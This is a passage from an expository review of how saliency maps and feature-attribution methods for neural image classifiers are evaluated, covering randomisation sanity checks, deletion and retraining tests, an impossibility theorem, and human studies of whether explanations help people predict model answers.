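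This shows that Guided Backpropagation maps can depend on what a network has learned, but it does not answer Sixt and colleagues' objection. A map may depend on the early layers, which respond to one object more than another, but not on the last layers, which choose between classes. Such a map could show whether a network used the espresso or the baboon, but not why it answered "espresso" rather than "banana". Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map cannot explain a model it does not depend on. They conclude that a careful version of the test may be too easy to pass, and so may not distinguish one method from another.

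Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a method can also pass the test for a bad reason. A method scores well when its maps from before and after scrambling have a low SSIM. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a very low SSIM, so a method that drew only noise would get an excellent score. Plain gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their success may come from this noise, and the test cannot distinguish that from real sensitivity to the weights.

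Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should survive some of the scrambling. The scrambling starts at the top layer, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, no layer above them can. When Binder and colleagues scrambled only the upper layers of a network, LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and a flagstick on a golf course, while the lake and the grass stayed dark. In another network, which has connections that carry signals around a layer, the class scores before and after scrambling a layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

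The result can also depend on the measure. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM about as high as those of Guided Backpropagation, even though Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) attributes the similarity of such maps to their low resolution, since coarse maps tend to look alike. Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the values but fails if it uses absolute values. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the outcome also depends on how the software generates the random weights, although every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified responded to scrambling.

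Adebayo and colleagues proposed the tests as a way of ruling methods out before use, and described the work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict". Some later researchers have treated a pass as evidence in a method's favour. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity of its maps before and after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that random speckle would also have produced low similarity.

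### Deletion, insertion and retraining

Other tests alter the image instead of the network. To compute a deletion score, software hides pixels in order from most to least highlighted, runs the network after each step, and plots the class score. If the map correctly identifies the pixels that mattered, the class score should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "wolf". Hiding the top tenth of the pixels lowers the score to 0.3 with one map and to 0.8 with another, so the first map does better.

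Insertion instead starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most highlighted pixels first. The score should rise early, so a large area under the curve is good.

The main weakness of both tests is that they use altered images unlike anything in the training data. When grey squares cover half of a wolf, the network's score for "wolf" may fall because the network was never trained on images with grey squares. Filling the gaps with a blurred copy of the photograph makes the images less strange, but Baer and colleagues note that results can depend on how the software alters the input and can differ between classes. The tests' scores also reflect properties other than faithfulness, such as how compact an explanation is.

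Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain in 2019 to deal with the unfamiliar images that blanking out pixels creates. The method computes a heat map for every image, blanks out the most highlighted pixels in both the training and test sets, and trains a new network on the altered training images. Because the new network is trained on images with blank areas, if it is much less accurate than the original, the missing pixels probably carried information about the answer.

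This takes far more computing. A more basic drawback is that the new network is not the one the heat maps explain. It may learn to use something the original network never used, and its accuracy will then stay high even if the maps correctly identified what the original relied on.

Researchers don't need to alter images if they already know where the evidence is. They usually construct artificial data so that only one region determines the right answer, then measure how much the heat map overlaps that region. Intersection over union, for example, divides the area the two share by the total area they cover together. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest-scoring point lies inside the region.

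The overlap score assumes that the network uses the region it is supposed to use. High accuracy makes this likely but does not guarantee it, because a network can rely on a cue that the designers overlooked. A map that correctly showed that cue would then receive a lower score.

The same map can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The faithful heat map of the pneumonia classifier highlights the metal token. Hiding the token lowers the score for "pneumonia", so the map does well on deletion. If the software blanks out the token in every X-ray and trains a new network, that network may learn to use the lungs instead and stay accurate, so the map does badly on remove-and-retrain. The map also has no overlap with a radiologist's outline of the clouded lung. A false map that coloured the lung would do well on overlap but badly on deletion.

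Binder and colleagues found that two tests of explanation methods gave conflicting results on real networks. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, and Integrated Gradients when they scrambled the network's weights. It clearly outperformed all three when they replaced parts of the image with a blurred copy and compared the change in the network's output with the map. This may be because blurring an object's outline makes the object harder for almost any network to recognise, so a map of edges can do well without being specific to the network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) similarly notes that methods which failed the randomisation tests had performed better than others on earlier metrics. Binder and colleagues advise against choosing or rejecting a method on the weight-scrambling test alone.

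### Different maps for the same image

Heat maps of the same image can differ because the networks differ or because the methods do. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, provide evidence on both. They tested whether heat maps could reveal which cues people use to judge how authentic a picture looks, using 1,367 AI-generated images with ratings from 25 people. They took six existing image networks, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small network on top of each to predict the average rating. They trained each small network ten times, with different random starting points and different divisions of the data.

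People disagree about authenticity, so even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.82 with these average ratings. The two best networks reached 0.62 and 0.63, which Re Depaolini and Hasson describe as about 80 per cent of that maximum.

Repeated training of the same network produced similar explanations, with an average correlation between Grad-CAM maps of 0.78 to 0.99, depending on the network. The fixed weights probably account for much of this stability, since only the small additional network varied. The maps agreed less on the most highlighted areas. For DenseNet161, the network with the lowest agreement, the top 5 per cent of pixels in two maps had an average intersection over union of only 0.41.

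Different networks produced different explanations. Agreement between their Grad-CAM maps was low to moderate on average but strong for some images. Pixel masking hides small squares of the image and records how far the predicted rating falls. Its average correlations were close to zero, except between two closely related networks, VGG16 and VGG19, where the correlation was 0.35. LIME maps also agreed poorly.

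None of this proves that the maps were unfaithful, because the networks may have used different cues, and there is evidence that some did. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by tracking quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the contribution of quality, the predictions of the two VGG networks had no detectable relationship with authenticity, and those of the other four correlated with it only weakly, between 0.15 and 0.24.

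The disagreement does undermine using heat maps to learn about people. Two psychologists with successful networks of similar accuracy might reach different conclusions, one that people look at faces and the other that they look at backgrounds. They could not tell who was right from the stability of the explanations either, because predictions were not significantly more accurate for images on which a network's ten maps agreed more closely.

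Two explanation methods can disagree even when they describe the same model. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of 60 networks into an ensemble, which predicted the ratings better than any of its members, with a correlation of 0.73. When they explained the ensemble with LIME and with pixel masking, the two sets of maps had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6. Some of the gap may come from LIME's linear approximation, which captured about 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the ensemble's output when parts of the image were missing. The methods also measure different things, which may contribute to the gap.

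It is also possible to alter an explanation while the model's predictions stay the same.

### A limit on what attributions can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an important group of methods, even when computed perfectly, can fail to show what a model would do if one feature changed. For example, they may not show whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances, or whether a mark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

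The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from each feature, every feature gets the score it would get on its own.

Imagine someone who sees only the scores and must decide whether the model's output depends on a particular feature near the current input. Specificity is the probability that she correctly answers "no" when it does not, and sensitivity is the probability that she correctly answers "yes" when it does. Both refer to the worst case among all the models she might be facing. For any complete and linear method, and any rule she might use to interpret the scores,

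specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, while always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both strategies reach the limit, a sum of 1, without using the scores, so no way of interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

Two invented models, each with one input, can receive the same score but respond differently to a small change in that input. As the input rises from a baseline of 0 to its actual value of 2, model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 when the input reaches 1, then falls to 1 when it reaches 2. Completeness requires the score to equal the overall change in output, so it is 1 for both models. Yet a small further increase in the input would raise A's output and lower B's, if each continues in the same direction. Bilodeau and colleagues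 prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that has both, because the model's behaviour further from the input can always be chosen to produce that score.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values some distance away, as a black image normally does. It also requires a family of possible models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second requirement.

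People do make the inference that the theorem shows is unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's survival measure. But a feature that matters a great deal can also score zero if its effects cancel out between the baseline and the input.

The theorem concerns a worst case that may never occur in a network trained on real data, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found misleading scores in two other settings. In a family of one-input curves too simple for the theorem to apply, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained networks on five datasets of ordinary measurements and three of images, varied single features by up to 10 per cent of their range, and compared each model's real behaviour with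 what the scores implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the ordinary measurements, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

The image result should be interpreted cautiously because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel rarely affects a network much. People read heat maps by region, and the experiments did not test regions, although Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem itself to groups of features.

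Attribution scores can still be informative despite the theorem. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. The plain gradient can reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. Someone who knows more about the model than the scores show may also be able to rule out the cases where the scores would mislead them. The scores can also be right about what they measure. In the example, both models' outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline.

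The theorem also does not prevent anyone from changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels where a watermark appears, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change in the pixels moves the output by over 1 per cent, with no false alarms. This assumes that the model's output cannot change faster than its input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach is much better suited to checking a suspected cue, such as the metal token, than to searching a whole image for an unknown one.

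## Whether people can predict the model's answers, including its mistakes

Simulation tests can measure what people learn from an explanation by asking them to predict the network's answers. Computational checks can't measure this, though they can show that an explanation misdescribes the network. The network's mistakes are harder to predict than its correct answers, because knowing the subject helps little. Four of the main experiments date from 2018 to 2021. Their networks are now old, but two of the methods they tested, Grad-CAM and LIME, still appear in research from 2026.

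### Feedback compared with explanations

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a network for visual question answering (VQA), which receives a photograph and a question about it and picks one of 1,000 possible answers. The network's answers followed patterns that a person could learn. When asked the colour of a small object, it might name the dominant colour of the whole scene, and it often used only the first few words of the question.

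The researchers hired 280 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. After each practice photograph, some workers also learned what the network had done.

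Without feedback, workers were right 62.7 per cent of the time about whether the network would succeed, not much better than the 58.3 per cent they would have scored by always predicting success. Feedback raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points. When workers predicted the network's exact answer, feedback raised their accuracy from 21.3 to 51.1 per cent. Part of this gain probably came from learning which answers the network often gave, such as "no" to the question about rain. But choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored only 31.4 per cent, so the workers must also have learned how the answers varied with the photograph.

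Explanations did not significantly improve workers' predictions, whether the explanations came with feedback, without feedback, or only during practice. Workers saw bars showing the network's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), maps of the words and image regions it weighted most, or a Grad-CAM map.

The Grad-CAM maps did contain information about the network's mistakes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a second network to predict failures. It was right 65 per cent of the time when given the question and the photograph, and 73 per cent when given the question and the Grad-CAM map. However, each worker had 50 examples, whereas the second network learned from about 81,000, according to *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier version of the study. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that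 weren't there.

The earlier version also mentions two researchers who predicted failures without feedback. The one who worked on visual question answering was right 80 per cent of the time, and the other, who worked in a different part of computer vision, was right 60 per cent. Two people are too few to prove much, but their scores fit the idea that familiarity with a network helps people predict its failures more than these explanations did.

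### Explanations that give the answer away

The workers in that experiment saw an explanation of the same answer they had to predict. Hase and Bansal criticised this design in 2020 because the explanation can leak the answer. For example, a heat map that marks "dull" and "lifeless" in a film review reveals that the network classified it as negative. Leakage normally raises scores, so it makes positive results from such a design hard to interpret but does not undermine the negative result of Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

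Hase and Bansal therefore never showed participants explanations for the inputs whose answers they had to predict. In the counterfactual test, the model's answer stayed the same for half of the changed inputs, so participants who copied the original answer would have scored only 50 per cent. Participants also had to predict every answer. If they could skip inputs, a method could look good because its explanations applied to a few easy cases.

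The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the answers of a network that either classified film reviews or judged from a personal record whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers collected 2,166 predictions and compared five explanation methods. One, the decision path, edits the input step by step until the answer changes, and another combines the other four. The table gives the simulation gains in percentage points, with 95 per cent margins of error. The columns for each kind of data pool both tests, and the columns for each test pool both kinds of data.

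| Method | Film reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Rules | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision path | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

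Only two gains exceed their margins of error, those for LIME on personal records and for prototypes in the counterfactual test. Even these are uncertain, because the table contains twenty comparisons and about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance if no method had any effect. Practice could also account for some of the improvement, since no group went through both rounds without explanations. But with margins of around ten points, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

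Prototypes helped only in the counterfactual test, where the explanation stayed on the screen. In the forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and some found this difficult.

One film review shows how an explanation can help people predict a network's answer. The network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and still did when "sucks" was replaced with "bothers". Three of six predictions about the changed review were right before people saw explanations, and five of six were right with LIME or prototypes. LIME had given most of the positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which remained in the changed review.

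Showing participants more explanations at once did not produce better predictions. On personal records, they rated the combination 5.1 out of 7 on average, second to LIME, but it improved their predictions by only 0.3 points. Later researchers have adopted the two-round counterfactual test for language models. One such study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), did find that the models' written explanations improved predictions.

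### Guessing a known mistake

*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested whether heat maps help people understand why a classifier made a mistake. Each of 150 Mechanical Turk workers saw a photograph with its correct label, learned that an algorithm had misidentified it, and tried to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. The other four options were random picks from the 1,000 categories in ImageNet.

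In one condition, workers also saw five heat maps. One came from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from a perturbation method that blacked out everything except the 20, 40 or 50 per cent of the image that best preserved the network's output. The correct label was never among the options, so workers could not succeed just by recognising the object.

In the first experiment, workers were right 73 per cent of the time with the maps and 81 per cent without them. The two conditions used different sets of 100 photographs, and most workers took part in both. Confusion between similar-looking things, the easiest kind of mistake to guess without maps, accounted for 47 of the photographs shown without maps and 28 of those shown with them. If both sets had contained the same mix of mistakes, accuracy without maps would have been about 79 per cent, so the difference in mix explains only a small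 part of the gap.

A follow-up experiment avoided the problem by showing 200 new photographs in both conditions to separate groups of workers. Accuracy was 63 per cent with the maps and 73 per cent without them. Shen and Huang also sorted the mistakes by their probable cause:

| Probable cause of the mistake | Photographs | Accuracy with maps | Accuracy without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
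| It labelled another object in the photograph | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| It confused similar-looking things | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| It relied on the surroundings | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The "correct" label was wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Only the drops for similar-looking things and for surroundings were statistically significant. More than half of the photographs involved similar-looking things, and those photographs account for nearly all of the overall drop.

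### Why the maps may have done harm

Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may not describe the network well enough, that heat maps may be a poor format, or that the methods may work badly on the inputs where the classifier fails. They did not test these possibilities, but their results and later experiments provide some evidence.

The results for similar-looking things suggest a problem with the heat map format. If a network labels a husky "wolf", the heat map highlights the dog, which does not help the reader work out the wrong label. Without the maps, she would probably ask which of the five options looks most like a husky and get the right answer. Five maps may distract her from that question. A heat map should be more useful when the network has labelled another object in the photograph, because the reader then needs to know which part of the photograph influenced the label. Accuracy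 on those photographs was slightly higher with maps, but the difference could be due to chance.

The format does not explain the drop for mistakes caused by the surroundings. In Shen and Huang's example, the network labelled a photograph of a bathroom that contained no curtain "shower curtain". A faithful map would have highlighted the bathroom, which should have made the wrong label easier to guess. The maps of these photographs may have been unfaithful, or workers may have misread them, but eighteen photographs are too few to tell.

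Misleading maps can make people worse at predicting a model's answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to predict a classifier's answers from a few examples. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out visually in each photograph. These maps were unrelated to the classifier, and the group predicted its answers less well than people who saw no maps. To find out whether unfaithful maps also caused Shen and Huang's result, researchers would have to vary how correct the maps are while keeping the format the same, as Baer and colleagues did with curves.

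Maps also seem to be less informative when the classifier is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people a photograph with four Grad-CAM maps, each for a different category, and asked them to pick the category the network had chosen. For photographs of birds, people were right 69 per cent of the time when the network was correct and 54 per cent when it was wrong. For everyday objects, the figures were 48 and 36 per cent. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so the maps still helped somewhat, but they helped less on misclassified photographs, the kind that Shen and Huang used.

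### Telling correct answers from wrong ones

*HIVE* mainly examined whether explanations help people tell a network's correct answers from its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies, each with 50 workers from Mechanical Turk. Besides Grad-CAM, they tested three networks that compute their answer and explanation together. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the photograph and displays it as a heat map. ProtoPNet compares parts of the photograph with prototypes, which are patches of training images. ProtoTree also compares the photograph with prototypes but arranges the comparisons in a series of yes-or-no steps. Participants did not see the names of the predicted categories, so they had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

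In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. These are the results for photographs of birds:

| Method | Correct answers that people believed | Wrong answers that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% |

Kim and colleagues attribute participants' frequent belief in wrong answers to confirmation bias. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations caused people to believe the answers. (Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the category names were hidden.) Participants may have tended to say "correct" when they were unsure, but that would not explain why they believed wrong answers almost as often as correct ones with Grad-CAM and ProtoTree.

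In the other main task, participants compared four possible answers with their explanations and tried to choose the correct one, so a tendency to agree could not affect the result. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly for 71 per cent of the birds the network had classified correctly, but for only 26 per cent of those it had misclassified, about the same as guessing. With BagNet, the figures were 46 and 32 per cent. The Grad-CAM maps often showed people which category the network predicted but did not help them see when it was wrong.

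People had particular trouble with ProtoTree, and the tree itself was probably not the reason. When Kim and colleagues gave participants a simple decision tree, the participants judged its predictions correctly 86.5 per cent of the time. But participants' ratings of how similar two patches were barely correlated with the network's own scores (0.06). Someone can therefore follow each step of such an explanation and still not see why the network scored a wing in one photograph as similar to a wing in another.

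Despite these results, participants valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a network without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. They rated their understanding between "fair" and "good" and lowered the rating slightly after learning their scores.

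A recent study without human readers suggests that the difficulty is partly in the saliency maps themselves. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays and evaluated 303,768 decisions by each, at the original hospital and at sites in the United States and Vietnam. They scored every saliency map by how strongly it concentrated on an outlined region of the chest, then measured whether adding this score to the network's confidence helped to detect errors.

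Adding the map's score hardly improved the detection of mistakes. It never raised the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, by more than 0.011. For one of the networks, the relation between the score and correctness reversed between hospitals, so a doctor who had learned at one hospital to trust answers whose maps highlighted the expected anatomy could be misled at another. The score captures only one property of a map, and a doctor might notice something else that helps, but the study gives no reason to use the area a map highlights as a warning sign.

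### Matching the explanation to the network

Results for one kind of explanation may not carry over to another network. In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted the answers of small networks that used six attributes to judge either the quality of a wine or whether a mushroom was edible. The explanations described the whole network rather than individual decisions. Some participants saw a weight for each attribute, some saw a decision tree of rules, and others saw both.

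Weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. This may be one reason earlier comparisons disagreed about which format is better. It may also help explain why LIME, which gives weights, improved predictions for personal records but not film reviews in Hase and Bansal's study, although they did not test this.

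Participants could use the rules while they were on the screen but had trouble recalling them later, which made their predictions of the network's answers less accurate. They did not have this trouble with weights. In another task, participants had to change one attribute so that the network would give a different answer, and they found this harder than predicting the answer to a given input. Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of how people reason in these tasks and used it to estimate that participants who had seen rules relied on a quick guess about which attribute to change in about 43 per cent of these trials. This strategy was fast but the least accurate.

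### Feeling able to predict

Schuff and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system seems to people. Participants rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give," on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers began with 60 statements and narrowed them down through expert reviews, interviews and a study of 200 people.

The statements cover two reasons why a system may seem unpredictable. A person may not have seen enough of its answers, or the answers may be partly random. More experience helps only with the first problem. After a thousand throws of a die, for example, a person knows well how it behaves but still cannot predict the next throw.

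In the study of 200 people, a fictional system sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. Participants noticed when it was inconsistent, and rated the most consistent version about two points higher than the least consistent one. However, a second group of 200, who predicted the answers of a restaurant review classifier, did not rate its more random versions as less predictable. The correlation between how predictable they found the classifier and how well they predicted its answers was only 0.05.

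Schuff and colleagues suggest that people judge whether a restaurant review is positive and mistake that judgment for knowledge of the system. People cannot do this with shapes, because nobody has a prior opinion about whether a blue circle belongs in class A. The mistake matters because the review classifier made systematic errors, such as classifying "Not bad!" as negative. It made such errors on half of the 20 examples that participants studied.

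In the review study, Schuff and colleagues also compared people who saw explanations with people who did not. They estimated that people were 5 percentage points more accurate with heat maps and 4 points more accurate with bar charts, but the margins of error were about 6 points, so there may have been no benefit. The explanations were faithful to the model, so errors in them cannot be the reason for the weak result. But the displays showed only how much each word counted, not whether it made the answer more positive or more negative.

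## Whether more faithful explanations produce better understanding

The explanations in Schuff and colleagues' review study were faithful by design, yet people learned little or nothing from them. Researchers who develop explanation methods still compare them mainly by faithfulness scores, assuming that people learn more from explanations with better scores. Testing this assumption requires changing how faithful an explanation is while keeping everything else about it the same. This is hard with a real network because nobody knows exactly what a correct explanation of its answers would look like, and the available scores can conflict.

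### Four levels of correctness

Baer and colleagues got around this in their curve experiment by simulating the AI instead of using a network. They generated curves of 200 points, each a random walk (a line that moves up or down by small chance steps) plus a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide. The random walk produced bumps of about the same size, so participants needed the heat map to find the one that determined the class. They also couldn't rely on prior knowledge, as people can with photographs of dogs. The heat map coloured the stretch with the peak or valley but looked the same for both, so it did not reveal the class.

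To make the heat maps less correct, the researchers slid the coloured stretch sideways until it overlapped the real one by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. The colours, the smoothness and the amount of noise stayed the same. Each of the 200 participants saw heat maps of one level only. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves and learned the real answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback but still with heat maps. These are the results for the second 20, where guessing would have scored 50 per cent:

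| Overlap with the real stretch | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Less correct explanations led to much worse performance at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent is inconclusive. Baer and colleagues treated a drop of 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 curves, as large enough to matter. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher at 85 per cent correctness, so there may have been no loss or a loss well over 10 points. The result is inconclusive partly because scores in the fully correct group varied more than the standard deviation of 17.3 points that the researchers had assumed when planning the sample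 size.

People's accuracy fell when the correctness of the explanations dropped from 85 to 70 per cent, but hardly changed when it dropped from 70 to 55. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 70 and 100 per cent, below which further errors make no difference. If they are right, a developer who slightly improves a poor explanation method may raise its faithfulness score without helping anyone understand the model better.

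The evidence for a threshold is weaker than it looks, however. The estimated drop was 6.6 points between 100 and 85 per cent overlap and 8.1 points between 85 and 70 per cent, so a steady decline would fit this range just as well. The results may flatten below 70 per cent only because people at that level were already just 4.4 points above guessing, which left almost no room for a further drop.

Still, it took surprisingly little error to reach that floor. At 70 per cent overlap, the coloured stretch was only nine points out of place on a 200-point curve and covered most of the peak or valley.

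### Who benefited

The fully correct group averaged 69 per cent, but 23 of its 51 people scored at least 80 per cent, while many of the others were close to guessing. With 70 or 55 per cent overlap, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Making the heat maps more correct therefore seems to have helped more people work out how to use them, rather than making everyone slightly better.

More than half of the people with perfect heat maps scored below 80 per cent, and choosing a more faithful explanation method could not have helped them. Some people apparently paid attention only to the colouring. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the heat map. These people might have done better with clearer instructions or a different display.

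Those who succeeded did so quickly. In the fully correct group, average accuracy over the practice curves was reliably above chance by the seventh curve. The other three groups' averages were never reliably above chance during practice.

### What a correct prediction shows

Only 14 of the 51 people in the fully correct group could name the real rule, that the AI looked for a local peak or valley. Twelve of these 14 scored at least 80 per cent, so people who could state the rule could usually apply it. But 11 others also scored at least 80 per cent without naming it. Nine of them described something else, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern.

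These 11 people may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, which is quite likely with an abstract curve. Or they may have learned a habit, such as answering "A" when the coloured part bulged upwards, without forming a correct idea of what the AI did. A single written question is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The mismatch was reversed in the 85 per cent group, where seventeen people named the rule but nine of them scored below 80 per cent. The shifted colouring may have led these nine to apply the right rule to slightly the wrong part of the curve. Some may also have understood less than it seemed, because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

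Prediction is therefore an imperfect measure of understanding, but it is a useful minimum requirement, since someone who cannot predict a simple AI with the explanation in front of them is unlikely to make better decisions because of it. A prediction score's meaning also depends on whether people can see the explanation during the test. Baer and colleagues displayed it, so they measured whether people could interpret an explained decision. Predicting new decisions without help, which they did not test, would have been almost impossible with these curves.

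People's own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. In the group shown fully correct explanations, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). Within that group, the ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who scored at least 80 per cent. At the other three levels, most of the correlations were close to zero, even at 85 per cent overlap, where some people still predicted very well. People using a real system don't know whether its explanations are correct, so they can't tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

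### How far the curve experiment reaches

The experiment depended on a simple setup, which limits how far its results apply to real networks. The simulated AI followed one easy rule and was always right, whereas a real network combines many cues and makes mistakes. The researchers tested only one kind of error in the explanations, a sideways shift of a single region. Real heat maps can also scatter colour over irrelevant areas or trace the edges of everything in the picture.

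Every group saw some kind of heat map, so the experiment cannot distinguish uninformative heat maps from ones that drew people's attention to the wrong place. It is also unknown where existing methods fall on the scale from 55 to 100 per cent. Overlap with a known region is only one measure of correctness, and it cannot be calculated from a method's deletion score.

### Comparing scores across real methods

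Other researchers have tested existing explanation methods on real networks to see whether those that score better on automatic evaluations also help people more. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 people judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Some saw only the label and the network's confidence. Others also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the part of the image that best preserves the network's score.

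The researchers compared each heat map's score with how often people judged the label correctly, for photographs the network had labelled correctly. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday objects, depending on the score, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases.

These scores measure overlap with a box a person drew around the object, not faithfulness. People could also succeed with a poor heat map by recognising the object themselves.

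A further comparison by Nguyen and colleagues is more informative. One group saw maps from a program that highlights whatever object stands out in a photograph and knows nothing about the network being explained. Over all the photographs, including some that the researchers had altered to fool the network, people judged the labels with this accuracy:

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
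|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map unrelated to the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday objects, the unrelated maps were about as useful as the real ones. On dog breeds, people did significantly better with the unrelated maps than with extremal perturbation. Grad-CAM maps barely changed accuracy compared with no map, so there was almost no benefit for a faithfulness score to predict. On everyday objects, people did significantly better with the similar images than with Grad-CAM, so for this task the kind of explanation mattered more than the quality of the heat map.

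Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had people predict the network's answers, which is closer to what Baer and colleagues did. They tested six heat-map methods on three tasks with 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, usually with heat maps as well, and then predicted its answers for seven new images. The new images had no heat maps, so participants had to apply what they had learned. A method's utility was the accuracy of people who had studied its heat maps divided by the accuracy of people who had studied the images without them, combined across the three rounds. A utility above 1 means the heat maps helped.

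The best method depended on the task. On photographs of huskies and wolves, where the network relied on the background, Grad-CAM had a utility of 1.34 and the plain gradient 1.06. On leaves from two plant families, the plain gradient had a utility of 1.13, and Grad-CAM's 1.10 was not a significant improvement. On kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused, no method helped.

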